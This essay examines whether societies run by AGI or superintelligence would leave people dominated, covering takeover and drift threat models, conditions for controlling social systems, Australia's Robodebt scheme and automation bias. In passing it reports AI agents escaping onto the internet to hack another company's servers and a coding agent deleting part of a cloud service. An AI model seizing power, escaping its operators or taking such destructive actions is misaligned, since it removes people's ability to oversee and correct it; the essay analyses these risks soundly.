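# Loss of human control over societies led by AGI or superintelligence

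## The claim and its terms

Loss of human control over societies is a hypothetical outcome of AI development in which machines run governments, firms and markets and people can no longer correct what the machines do. Writers on AI safety usually discuss it alongside the worry that AI might wipe people out. The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, points out that losing control to AI need not mean an existential catastrophe, since people might live on with a superintelligence deciding everything. He calls their position "dominated". The claim at issue is that this word is accurate, and that people would live under domination if machines led their institutions without effective human oversight, even if the machines treated them well.

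### AGI, ASI and social systems

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as skilled people across nearly all cognitive work. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is far more capable than people at nearly all of that work. A social system is a lasting arrangement that governs, employs, supplies or judges people, such as a state, a firm or a market.

Researchers disagree about what should count as AGI and whether it is possible. The physicist Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, objects to the common definition "human-level AI" because it doesn't specify which humans or which abilities, or account for what machines already do better than anyone. He prefers to look for a combination of high autonomy (acting independently), high generality (handling many kinds of task) and high intelligence (doing them well). A highly capable general system that acts only when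 asked a question would be AGI by the capability definition above but not by Aguirre's. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argued in a 2023 book that general intelligence in machines is impossible. The Oxford philosopher Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, considers their argument and concludes that nobody understands general intelligence well enough to be confident either way.

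Aguirre imagines ASI systems that work hundreds of times faster than people and form larger and more effective groups than people can, so that they could replace companies or nations as well as individuals. An ASI might replace a whole ministry, whereas an AGI might fill one post in it, though enough copies of an AGI could perhaps replace the ministry too.

### How far a machine can lead

Ability alone does not put a machine in charge. In a city housing office with more applicants than flats, for example, a system at the lowest degree of machine leadership advises by ranking the applicants, and an officer reads the files and chooses. At the next degree, the system chooses and the officer signs. At the highest, the system chooses, assigns the flat and sends the letter, and a person looks at the case only if somebody complains. An office that relies on sign-off can reach the highest degree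 without changing its rules. An officer who signs forty allocations a day may well read them, but nobody can read four thousand, and at that volume the system is fully in charge.

Existing scales don't always have a level for this. One by Hossain and Yeasin, which Yampolskiy cites, has no level at which a person signs off on the machine's decisions. It runs from an operator that carries out commands, through a servant and an assistant, to an associate that suggests a course of action, a guide that leads human activity and a commander that replaces the human.

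His own classification is based on whose judgement fills in the content of an order. Suppose a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop. Under what he calls explicit control, the car brakes at once, even in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe spot. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and stops at the gym, because it has concluded that the passenger would benefit from a workout. Whose judgement is used is a separate matter from whether a person signs off on each decision. A speed camera issues fines without anyone's signature, yet it applies a rule that people wrote. The worry about whole societies is most acute where a machine both carries out its own decisions and judges what people need.

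### The argument in five steps

The case for the claim runs as follows.

1. Societies hand more and more decisions to machines.
2. They come to depend on those machines.
3. Human oversight stops being effective: people can no longer notice a wrong decision, understand it, and stop or reverse it in time.
4. Whoever decides for others without an effective check dominates them.
5. So the machines would dominate people.

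People can hand decisions over to machines without any conspiracy or blunder. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) predicts that they will do so increasingly as AI improves, sometimes because they are lazy, tired or overwhelmed, and sometimes because following the machine's advice would give them a better life than choosing freely. *Machine Ruling* (2015) recommends this handover. It argues that machines have no moods to distort their judgement, can take in far more information than people can, and spare a society the risk of picking an unsuitable leader. People would do what they are good at and enjoy life, and leave management and coordination to the machines.

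The evidence that people are already handing decisions over to AI is modest. *When Autonomy Breaks* reports a finding that users would rely on a language model for advice about property, tax, tenancy and traffic law, but not about divorce or civil proceedings. It also quotes a user of the companion chatbot Replika who describes making decisions together with it. People who won't consult a chatbot about divorce are some way from wanting AI to run a government ministry. But individuals rarely get to choose who runs a ministry, and a government may hand over decisions that its citizens would have kept for themselves.

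Dependence on a system doesn't imply that oversight of it has failed. A hospital depends on its electricity supply, but engineers still understand the grid and can repair it. Dependence makes a system disruptive to switch off. Oversight fails when people can't tell a wrong decision from a right one, or find out only when it is too late, and that claim needs a separate argument. Yampolskiy offers one, but his standard is control and safety with 100% certainty, which ministers have never had over a civil service either. Showing that control of advanced AI must be imperfect doesn't establish the third step, which requires oversight so poor that it no longer works.

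The fourth step is a claim in political philosophy rather than a forecast. It draws on Philip Pettit's theory that a person is unfree under a master who could interfere at will, even if the master never does. The words "without an effective check" matter because someone can have power over others without dominating them. Bales borrows an example from the philosopher Amy Allen, in which an honourable basketball coach decides on training and positions with the team's consent and for the players' benefit. Yampolskiy gives the opposite example of babies, who are much better off with parents who are far more capable and take good care of them, but who are not in control. Whether adults should mind being in that position is a question about values, which measuring AI capability can't answer.

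### Seizure and drift

Machines could come to lead a society by taking power or being given it. Aguirre writes of superhuman AI that "we will grant power to it, or it will take it."

Seizure, which Bales calls takeover, requires machines with goals. The argument is that some AI systems will choose actions because they promote a goal. Money, technology and political influence help with almost any goal, so many such systems will try to acquire them. If these systems are more capable than people, more numerous, and already at work in armies and economies, they may succeed. Bales grants this for the sake of argument and asks what would follow, but he guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably, partly because he doubts some of the reasoning and partly because he expects people to act against the danger.

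Drift requires much less of the machines, which need no ambitions, only a record of making better decisions than people do. Yampolskiy's paper quotes at length an old statement of the idea. The quoted writer suggests that people would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, while society grew more complicated. Eventually the decisions needed to keep everything running would be too complex for any human to make intelligently, and the machines would be in effective control. The writer denies that people would knowingly give up power or that machines would deliberately seize it. Nobody could switch the machines off by then, because "turning them off would amount to suicide."

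Yampolskiy attributes the passage to *Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995) by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people and injured 23. Kaczynski sent the manifesto to two newspapers in June 1995 under the initials FC, for "Freedom Club", and threatened to mail a bomb with intent to kill unless one of them published it. The US Attorney General and the director of the FBI recommended publication, and the Washington Post printed the text as a separate pullout on 19 September 1995.

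Kaczynski's crimes don't bear on whether his reasoning is sound, but the reasoning has weak points. In the passage, he describes something that might happen without giving an example of it happening. He also assumes that nobody would keep up the skills needed to take decisions back from machines, although airlines, for instance, pay to keep pilots able to fly by hand. Yampolskiy quotes the passage to show the side effects of a superintelligence that successfully shares human values, whereas Kaczynski thought it impossible to guess how machines in charge would behave.

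*Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), a history of ideas about evolving machines, finds a much older version of this general picture in *Erewhon*, a novel by the Victorian writer Samuel Butler. Butler imagined people becoming weak and physically degenerate because all-caring machines had relieved them of the pressure of natural selection. He thought this might not be so bad, since the machines would probably look after people well, at least for as long as they needed people to maintain and reproduce them. In Kaczynski's version, people instead lose their grasp of what is going on, which could happen even if they were in excellent health.

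Drift can also make seizure easier. One reason Bales gives for thinking power-seeking machines might succeed is that people will already have voluntarily handed them a great deal of power.

### Three kinds of disempowerment

Bales distinguishes two meanings of "power" to show that machines can gain power without people losing it. Power over someone is the ability to get that person to do what they otherwise wouldn't. Power to do things is the capacity to act, and one party can gain it without anyone else losing out. For example, a researcher who cures a cancer gets rich, and the patients gain too. The usual reasons for expecting AI systems to gather power concern power to do things. Without further premises, they don't imply that people will be disempowered, meaning that they will lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes. Bales distinguishes three forms of disempowerment,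 which he calls domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement.

Bales uses "domination" to mean being under someone's illegitimate power, even if that power is never used. For example, a tenant whose landlord can evict her whenever he likes keeps quiet about the broken boiler, even though he has never evicted anyone. The conclusion of the five-step argument is domination of this kind, in which the power goes unused. Bales regards that case as relatively clear once AI systems are sufficiently capable and numerous, control crucial military and economic systems, and use that control to gather wealth and political power, so he concentrates on whether they would actively use their power. But he also assumes that the machines have no concern for human flourishing, so his judgement doesn't automatically apply to machines that people came to rely on because they served people well.

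Incapacitation is the loss of the capacity to build a good life, with food, shelter, friends and something worthwhile to do. A bottling plant can incapacitate villagers by pumping out the groundwater until their wells run dry, even if its managers give them no orders and never think about them. Bales thinks the risk from AI depends greatly on how broad its goals are. A trading system whose goal is to make as much money as possible, for ever, has a use for every resource there is, while one whose goal is to advise on a single trade within the next minute does not. He treats it as an open empirical question which kind of system people will end up with.

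Disenfranchisement is the loss of influence over where civilisation goes. For example, the residents of a company town may have good houses and fair wages but no say in what the company builds next. In Bales's example, humanity keeps the Earth while AI systems run the rest of the Milky Way. He admits that some people would deny that this is disempowerment.

None of the three guarantees the others. The townspeople have water but can't vote, and the villagers who lack water may be able to vote.

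Active domination is harder to argue for. The machines would plausibly have to be strong enough to overpower people yet weak enough to profit from human labour or fear human resistance, since otherwise they would have little reason to dominate people. The argument is also simplest if force serves them better than trade, though Bales allows that they might instead gain power over people through economic pressure and social manipulation. He concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment follow only from very strong assumptions about AI, that the existing arguments for those assumptions are speculative, and that the matter is unsettled. His conclusion is about takeover. He also mentions the possibility of a world too complex for people to steer, which he calls a form of disempowerment worth reflection, but he sets it aside.

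### Local and general loss of control

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and hacked into another company's servers for days. OpenAI had lost control of its own system, but society still controlled its courts, markets and other machines. This was a local loss of control, in which the operator can't steer a system but other people can still disconnect it, sue over it or regulate it. In a general loss, nobody can correct the machines that run the main social systems.

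*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviews 86 papers and sorts the large-scale dangers they describe into 13 categories. The "control" category covers AI that acts against human interests. "Governance" covers failures of regulation and oversight, "power" covers the concentration of power among those who own AI, and "irreversible change" covers damage to social structures that people may be unable to undo. A general loss of control would involve more than the "control" category. The review records the dangers scholars describe without judging how plausible they are, so it does not show how likely any of them is.

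A local loss of control could become general. Yampolskiy quotes a "global" version of the control problem, in which people must keep every advanced AI under control because a single escaped system might be enough to cause this. The fear is reasonable if the escaped system is far more capable than anything that could be used to stop it, but much less reasonable otherwise.

The operator may also stay in control while everyone else loses it. Aguirre warns that a handful of giant companies could absorb much of social and economic life into AI systems that they run. Other people would then be under the power of those who run the systems. That would also be domination, but it is a different claim from the claim that machines would lead society.

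Drift can also lead to a situation in which every operator controls its own system but nobody controls the whole. Suppose every bank in a country lets an AI system decide who gets credit, and each bank can switch its system off. If only one bank does so, it loses its customers to the others, whose AI systems continue to decide who gets credit.

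## What people need in order to control a social system

Most writers on AI use "control" narrowly, to mean the ability to make a machine behave. Each of those banks has control in this sense. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) use the word more broadly. They complain that even long discussions of loss of control don't first establish what control is, and they define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, a farmer who wants a cooked dinner but can't cook lacks control over it, even if his harvest is excellent.

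The definition excludes luck and inevitability. A lottery winner gets what he wanted but can't count on winning again, and nobody controls the sunrise, because the sun comes up whatever anyone does. How often people must succeed to count as reliable depends on the goal, and Chin and colleagues leave that threshold to whoever sets the goal. Computer engineers might accept equipment that works 95% of the time, but that rate would be unacceptable for a hospital's oxygen supply.

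Groups can be in control as well as individuals. In the Apollo programme, the United States set the goal of putting a man on the moon, and up to 400,000 workers helped to achieve it. Those workers also had goals of their own, as people inside any social system do. A delivery company, for example, sets routes and bonuses, but its drivers decide how to drive. The company can therefore control whether parcels arrive on time without directly controlling any of the trucks. It makes little sense to ask whether "people" are in control without specifying which people and what they are supposed to control.

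Chin and colleagues propose four conditions for controlling a social system. People must be able to set goals and change them. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. They need enough capacity to deal with the obstacles they meet. And if parts of the system pursue goals of their own, those goals must fit the goals of the whole system.

### Setting and changing goals

A parliament that is deadlocked on an issue has lost control of that issue, even if it has a competent civil service and enough money to carry out a decision, because it can't tell officials what to do.

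People also lose control when they can't change a goal that no longer makes sense, because they often have to give up a small goal to keep a larger one. Chin and colleagues describe a tourist who meets heavy traffic on the way to the airport. She can still get most of her holiday if she tries another route, books a later flight or goes the next day, but she may lose all of it if she insists on her original route.

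AI can make this harder. An institution may buy an expensive system for one goal and then find that it can't easily adapt the system to another. Suppose a city buys software that fills empty flats as fast as possible, and voters then elect a council that wants families to live near their children's schools. If the software can't be adapted to the new goal and the city can't afford to replace it, the election won't change how the city fills its flats. Chin and colleagues also consider systems that nobody can switch off, for instance because they run on a blockchain.

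An organisation can also let AI choose its goals. This is riskiest for long-term strategy, because people may not find out for years that a goal was a mistake. AI tools for management consulting typically optimise things that are easy to measure over a short period, such as revenue growth and cost reduction. A charity that adopted one plan after another from such a tool might end up raising a lot of money but doing little for the people it was founded to help, even if no single plan was obviously wrong. Chin and colleagues present this drift as a risk and don't document a case of it. They recommend that AI supply analysis for high-level goals and that people make the choice.

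### The control loop

A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the target, turns the heating on or off, and measures again. Governments do something similar with unemployment or disease, though much more slowly and with more disagreement. Decision-makers also need a reasonably accurate model of the system to predict what their interventions will do.

The loop can fail at the sensing stage even when everyone does their job properly. A bus company that plans its routes using data from its timetable app may cut routes that elderly people depend on, because many of them don't use the app. Information can also reach decision-makers without changing what they do. In 1986, engineers correctly warned that the space shuttle Challenger's rubber seals might fail in the cold, but NASA's managers launched it anyway, and it broke up. And a good decision can take effect too late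 to help, as when a patient's infection spreads while the hospital waits for the right antibiotic.

AI systems already contribute to failures of each sort. Police have arrested the wrong people after errors by facial recognition systems, and some forces have paused use of the systems. People may defer to a machine's advice, especially under time pressure, so that the machine in effect decides even though a human is formally in the loop. An AI agent can also intervene when nobody wants it to. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro reportedly deleted and rewrote part of the company's cloud service, causing an outage of more than 13 hours.

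In most of these cases, people eventually noticed the failure and could do something about it. The third step of the argument for domination, that oversight stops working, requires failures that people can't find or can't correct in time.

### Requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, published the law of requisite variety in 1956. Under this law, a controller needs at least as many effective responses as there are disturbances to handle. If patients on a ward can get ten illnesses, each needing a different drug, and the cabinet holds only six of the drugs, even the most skilled nurse must leave four illnesses untreated.

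In Ashby's notation, disturbances D act on an environment T, and a regulator R has to keep the variables that matter, E, within a set of acceptable states η. If a disturbance pushes E outside η whatever R does, R can't control the outcome. R's response must be of the right kind, strong enough and fast enough. For example, a powerful heating system won't keep a room comfortable if its thermostat takes only one reading a year.

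Chin and colleagues distinguish what a controller could do from what it will do, and only the latter satisfies Ashby's law. In 2014 the Swiss air force operated only during business hours, so Switzerland had to call on the French and the Italians when an incident happened outside those hours. An official who has the legal power to overrule a machine but never has time to do so is in much the same position.

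AI can add to people's abilities, for example by predicting the structures of proteins or helping people who aren't programmers to write software. But it can also take abilities away from people who come to rely on it. Chin and colleagues cite three randomised trials by Liu and colleagues (2026) in which people practised with an AI assistant and then lost it without warning. On a task about fractions, they solved 57% of the test problems, against 73% for people who had never had the assistant. This shows that help can leave people worse at working alone, though a drop in fraction scores is far less serious than a civil service forgetting how to run a pension scheme.

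The payments company Klarna ran into a similar problem on a larger scale. It reported that its AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month and did the work of 700 agents. The assistant answered routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for people. But service quality fell, particularly in unusual cases, and the chief executive conceded that the cost-cutting had gone too far and committed to rehiring staff. The episode supports both sides of the argument, because the company lost capacity it needed but noticed and changed course while there were still people to hire. A government that waited thirty years to change course might not find anyone who remembered how to do the work.

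People can also lose requisite variety when their environment becomes harder to handle. An office that can easily answer one freedom-of-information request may miss the legal deadline if it receives 1,000 at once. AI makes it easy to overload institutions in this way. Courts now face fake evidence that takes much less effort to generate than to check, and scientific reviewers face large numbers of low-quality papers. In these cases people lose some control without any machine gaining it, which is why Chin and colleagues think that AI far below superintelligence can cause the problem.

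### A benefits office with five reviewers

An illustration with invented figures shows what volume does to oversight. Suppose an automated benefits office makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets 1% of them wrong, or 100 a day. It employs five reviewers, who each work eight hours and spend ten minutes on a file. Together they can check

5 × 8 × 60 ÷ 10 = 240 files a day.

If an office uses AI to make 10,000 decisions a day and 100 of them are wrong, five reviewers who each read 48 files a day will check 2.4% of the decisions. If they pick files at random, they will see about 2.4 of the errors, and the office will send out the other 97 or 98 unchecked. The reviewers may not recognise the errors they do see, since people often approve a machine's mistakes. If the office grows to 100,000 decisions a day with the same error rate, the same five people will check 0.24% of them and still see about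 2.4 errors, now out of 1,000. Reading every file would take 209 reviewers at 10,000 decisions a day and 2,084 at 100,000.

The reviewers' work is still useful. Over ten working days they should encounter about 24 errors. If the error rate doubles, they should encounter about 48, and somebody ought to notice. This works just as well at the higher volume, because a random sample's precision depends mainly on its size. And if most of the errors have one cause, such as a rule that miscalculates the income of self-employed parents, reviewing a single file might lead to a fix that prevents nearly all of them.

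So the office may have decent control over its average error rate and almost none over what happens to a particular family. That is enough for a minister who wants 99% of decisions to be right, but not for a claimant who wants her own rent paid.

Appeals help, because claimants know their own circumstances and can point reviewers to the right files. If 50 of the original 100 people with wrong decisions appeal, their files take 500 minutes to check, which is little more than a day's work for one reviewer. Appeals won't catch overpayments, because few people complain about them. They are also manageable only while few people appeal. If chatbots make appealing effortless and 3,000 people appeal every day, the office needs 63 reviewers for the appeals alone.

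The calculation shows that "a human reviews the decisions" can mean very little, so an office should say how many decisions it reviews, how it picks them, and which errors it expects to find. The calculation doesn't prove that people lose control whenever machines make decisions in bulk.

### Parts with the wrong goals

Even if the loop works and there are enough reviewers, the office can still fail if its parts work against its purpose. Their goals don't have to be identical. A delivery driver can dislike the company and dream of playing the guitar without causing a problem, as long as he delivers the parcels instead of stealing them.

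People often chase a measurement instead of what it was supposed to measure. The bank Wells Fargo faced accusations that it had pushed its staff so hard to open more accounts per customer that they set up fake ones. Parts of a social system can also interfere with each other. On Amazon, two booksellers' automatic pricing systems reacted to each other until the price of a single book passed $23 million, which neither seller wanted.

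An AI system can be the part of a social system that has the wrong goal. Between 2013 and 2019, authorities in the Netherlands used AI to flag benefits applicants as high-risk, and thousands of families faced false accusations of fraud. Chin and colleagues presume that the system was in effect looking for features related to nationality and patterns of income rather than fraud. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The country had not lost control in general, since its politics could still remove a government, but the correction came years too late for many of the families.

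Making the parts of a social system obey more strictly leaves the system less able to adapt. A company that dictates every turn its drivers take will have trouble when a road closes. An office that limits its AI to a short list of fixed rules will make the AI more predictable but less able to handle unforeseen cases. Chin and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between alignment and variety, and control depends on managing it continually.

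The four conditions overlap. The Challenger disaster may count as a lack of variety, because the seals couldn't cope with the cold, or as a misalignment of goals, because NASA's drive to launch often conflicted with its duty to launch safely. The conditions help identify where control has failed, but they don't measure how much control remains, and Chin and colleagues set no universal threshold below which people have lost it.

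### Control over AI and control over outcomes

The benefits office might have perfect control over its AI in the narrow sense that the system follows every instruction and a manager can switch it off at any moment. Families could still go hungry because the instructions were bad, or because automated appeals had swamped the reviewers. People can also get what they want without directly controlling a machine, as a company can get its parcels delivered without driving the vans. Chin and colleagues therefore argue that people should concentrate on keeping the ability to obtain what they care about, such as food and friendship, and that this doesn't always require direct control over AI.

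This is sensible for systems that people can outmanoeuvre or replace, but less reassuring for a system far more capable than its overseers. Chin and colleagues acknowledge that much of the existing debate concerns hypothetical AI against which controlling human institutions would not be enough.

People can also get good outcomes while being dominated. Suppose a machine runs a country's farms and shops. The citizens don't control the food supply if food arrives whatever they do. If it arrives because they ask for it, they seem to satisfy the definition of control, at least while the machine keeps complying. But on Pettit's theory, the machine would still dominate them unless they had some way to overrule it.

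### Whether people ever had control

According to Chin and colleagues, Edward Lee argued in 2021 that people never had control and so can't lose it. The social theorists Watson and Brezovec (2025) hold a related view, that nobody can command a political system from outside. In their view, people can only disturb the system and see how it reacts, so they would do better to become attuned to it than to try to control it.

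Watson and Brezovec are right that complete control of a society is impossible, because no government can foresee every disturbance and every government has to delegate. But people do have partial control, and they can lose it. Chin and colleagues point out that their own idea of control is close to the methods Watson and Brezovec recommend, such as observing how a system works and shaping its conditions. They also give a global example of partial control. Scientists found that chemicals called CFCs were thinning the ozone layer, countries agreed to ban them, and the layer has gradually begun to recover, even though nobody had complete control of the atmosphere or the world economy.

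Lee's objection is stronger against sweeping statements about humanity. Chin and colleagues themselves say that humanity has no defined authority, no explicit objectives and no deliberately designed control loop, so it is hard to say how much control humanity has now, let alone how much AI would take away. The objection is weaker for a ministry or a court, where people can compare what they could correct before and after the machines arrived. That comparison is necessary because a benefits office that has never been able to find its wrong refusals doesn't lose that ability when a machine makes them at the same rate.

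### Whether control is a good thing

The philosopher Sven Nyholm questions the assumption that more control is always better. Self-control is usually good, but control over other people can be terrible, as in slavery. He worries that complete control over humanlike robots might also be wrong, at least symbolically, because it would represent one person's control over another.

Vacek replied in 2023 that people want considerable control, and neither want nor need complete control. Considerable control is often acceptable even over other people. An employer, for example, may check an employee's work but may not interfere with her religion. It remains unclear which sort of control people would have over a machine that resembled a person, and if some machines turned out to be persons, Nyholm's worry would no longer be merely symbolic. But on Vacek's account, controlling another being isn't always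 wrong. People could keep the power to correct a machine that allocates housing without controlling everything else about it.

Nyholm's point also applies to social systems without robots. Chin and colleagues note that a government can strengthen its own control at the expense of the people it governs, and that AI may help it do so. A secret police with excellent sensors, quick decisions and obedient officers could meet all four conditions very well. Human control would protect the people being watched only if they had some of that control themselves, through elections, courts or appeals that can reverse a decision.

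## Australia's Robodebt scheme and the limits of human review

Australia took more than four years to stop Robodebt, an automated government scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits, even though it had elections, courts and an appeals tribunal. Between July 2015 and November 2019 the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, as the Federal Court of Australia found in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), its judgment on a class action by the people affected. The software behind these debts only compared two sets of records and did some division, so it was not intelligent in any sense.

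### How averaging produced false debts

These benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Someone who earns nothing in a fortnight gets the full payment for it, even if she earned well the month before. Recipients report their earnings each fortnight to Centrelink, the government's benefits service. The tax office holds figures from employers, but these often cover a whole year. Robodebt spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights it covered and treated the result as the person's actual income in each one. If that average was too high for the benefit she had received, the system claimed back the difference.

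An example with invented figures shows how this goes wrong. Suppose a casual worker picks fruit for half the year and earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, or $26,000 in all. For the other 13 fortnights she has no work, claims a benefit of $600 a fortnight, and correctly reports that she earned nothing. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $200 in a fortnight. Averaging gives her an income of

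26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 in every fortnight,

which would cut her benefit in each fortnight without work by

(1,000 − 200) × 0.5 = $400.

Over 13 fortnights this makes a debt of $5,200, and Robodebt's 10% penalty raises the bill to $5,720. She owes nothing, and her earnings were not $1,000 in any fortnight that year.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. But many people who need benefits have casual or intermittent work, and the Federal Court thought this should have been obvious to the ministers and senior officials in charge.

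Deanna Amato's case followed the same pattern. Centrelink spread her income for the 2012 financial year over 26 fortnights, although she was a student for part of that year, The Canberra Times reported in *Irrational government loses robodebt case in federal court*. According to Victoria Legal Aid, which brought her case, Centrelink claimed she owed $2,754 and sent the letters to her old address. She learned of the debt only when the government seized her tax refund, which Pro Bono Australia puts at $1,709.87. After she went to court, Centrelink recalculated the debt as $1.48, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

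### Fewer staff and a reversed burden of proof

The government had compared benefit records with tax records for years before Robodebt, but Robodebt changed how it handled mismatches. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, described the change in an overview of its findings, reprinted by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023) in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*. Under the old system, staff picked about 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies that seemed most likely to involve an overpayment. An officer read each file and contacted the recipient. If that didn't settle the matter, the officer required the employer to supply more detailed pay records.

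Robodebt turned the mismatch into a debt unless the recipient could disprove it. The government planned to run nearly the whole process online, with as little staff work as possible, because its predicted savings depended on this. Officials left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond on the website.

Recipients had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their employers had gone out of business. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the department had the legal power to demand the missing records itself. The department had instead left recipients, who were often poor or ill, to prove their earnings.

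Answering the letter could also produce a debt. Some people logged on and correctly confirmed the annual total from their employer, but nobody had warned them that the system would then average it. Many others never replied, which the government had reason to expect because only about 40% of people in its 2015 pilots had made contact. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those the online system had processed, had debts based on averaging. The notices didn't explain how the system had calculated the debts.

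### Stopping the scheme and repaying the money

In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required the government to consider actual fortnightly income. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way the government assessed income would stay the same.

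The public found out in December 2016 and January 2017, when newspapers and social media were full of stories about people whose debts were demonstrably wrong. Ministers defended the scheme. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about government, reported that the scheme's debts were accurate on the available information. Officials had given him a new legal opinion in favour of averaging, and had explained away the earlier one when he pressed for it. Ministers then cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

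Some people won their appeals. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled several times that income averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The department followed each ruling only in that person's case and kept averaging everyone else's income. This was easier because the tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions. A successful appeal can expose a faulty rule, as in the hypothetical benefits office of the previous section, but someone must then change the rule.

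In August 2018 a law firm sent the Department of Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible. Officials left the opinion in draft and didn't act on it. The practice changed only after two recipients, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, went to the Federal Court in 2019. In September that year the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, confirmed that averaged tax data couldn't establish a debt without further evidence. The government conceded Amato's case in November, and on the 19th Centrelink emailed staff telling them to stop raising debts on averages alone.

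Repayment took much longer. The government had collected about $751 million from some 381,000 people, and in 2020 it promised to refund them and cancel the outstanding debts. The Federal Court approved a further $112 million in June 2021. The Royal Commission's findings led to an appeal against that settlement, and Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that the court approved another $475 million on 23 June 2026. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Rowland said that the agreement, if approved, would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history. Services Australia, which now runs Centrelink, says the law firm administering the settlement expects to start making individually assessed payments only in mid-2028. Money can't repair some of the harm, and one mother told the court that her son had taken his own life after the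 government demanded a debt that, she said, he didn't owe.

How much officials knew about the scheme's unlawfulness is still partly disputed. The judge who approved the 2021 settlement saw little evidence that ministers or senior public servants had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission, with much more evidence, found it not credible that anyone closely involved in the proposal could have believed that income averaging had been dropped from it or no longer needed a change in the law. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two former public servants had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared four other people.

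Robodebt shows that oversight can fail without AGI or even machine learning. It is weaker evidence that machines would come to dominate people, because the government controlled its software throughout and ended the income averaging with an email. If anyone dominated the recipients, it was the state, which could take their tax refunds based on a calculation they couldn't see.

The recovery is evidence that human institutions can correct an automated system even after it has run for years. But it went as well as it did partly because the system was simple. A lawyer could understand the rule, and people could refute its results with payslips. Courts might have much more trouble with a system whose individual decisions nobody could reconstruct.

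### Whether a human reviewer would have been enough

The lawyer Raymond Sun told the trade publication IDM, in *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, that the Royal Commission's key message was basically "There should have been a human in the loop". The scheme's history suggests that having a human in the loop isn't enough. In 2015, before the website was ready, the department ran a manual version. Staff handled the cases, but they still relied on the tax data to raise a debt when a recipient didn't respond. An officer who has only the fruit picker's annual total and instructions to divide it by 26 will arrive at the same false debt of $5,200.

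Officers in the old system had protected people by investigating. Doing that for every letter would have been very expensive, since 20,000 letters a week is about a million a year, some fifty times the number of files that staff used to review. The government could instead have left most of the mismatches alone because, according to the Royal Commission, the roughly 20,000 files that staff had already reviewed for each year had probably yielded most of the overpaid money.

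Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give four conditions for an effective overseer, all of which are necessary:

- Causal power: the person can influence the system and what comes of it.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the system, the situation and the likely effects of stepping in.
- Self-control: the person can act on purpose and pay attention, which an exhausted reviewer may be unable to do.
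- Fitting intentions: the person wants to do the job properly.

How much power and knowledge a human overseer needs depends on the setting. Overseeing a spam filter requires less of both than overseeing a reactor.

In Robodebt, the knowledge, authority and will to cancel a wrong debt belonged to different people. The lawyers who advised in 2014 understood the problem but couldn't stop the scheme. Ministers and senior officials could have stopped it, and had ample warning by early 2017, but they defended it. A recipient knew what she had earned and had every reason to want the right answer, but she couldn't see the calculation and had no power beyond an appeal. Another reviewer would have made a difference only if that person had all three qualities. Defining effective oversight as the ability to notice, understand and stop a wrong decision leaves out the will to stop it.

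An employer can influence some of an overseer's intentions through the design of the job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that people are more likely to have suitable intentions if they find the work motivating and satisfying, though it acknowledges that designers may be unable to do much about overseers with conflicting interests. How much choice an overseer has may also matter. In an experiment on drone oversight, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the drone's crash, than participants who had one. The experiment measured participants' feelings rather than their performance, but it gives reason to worry about an officer whose only real option is to approve.

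### Automation bias

Even well-intentioned reviewers may trust a machine too much, which researchers call automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that result from it. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's wrong advice, for example by approving a false debt. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

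Whether people correct an AI system seems to depend partly on how much effort it takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants annotated data with suggestions from an AI system, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct the wrong suggestions if this took extra effort, or if they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Annotating data is very different from deciding whether a family owes money, but office reviewers can also often approve a decision with one click and must make three telephone calls to reject it.

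A reviewer who approves a mistake hasn't necessarily deferred to the machine, since she might have made the same mistake alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, discusses a way to distinguish deference from independent error. Researchers record a person's judgement before and after the advice, and count the cases in which wrong advice overturned a correct judgement. An agency could test its own reviewers this way, using a few old files with known answers.

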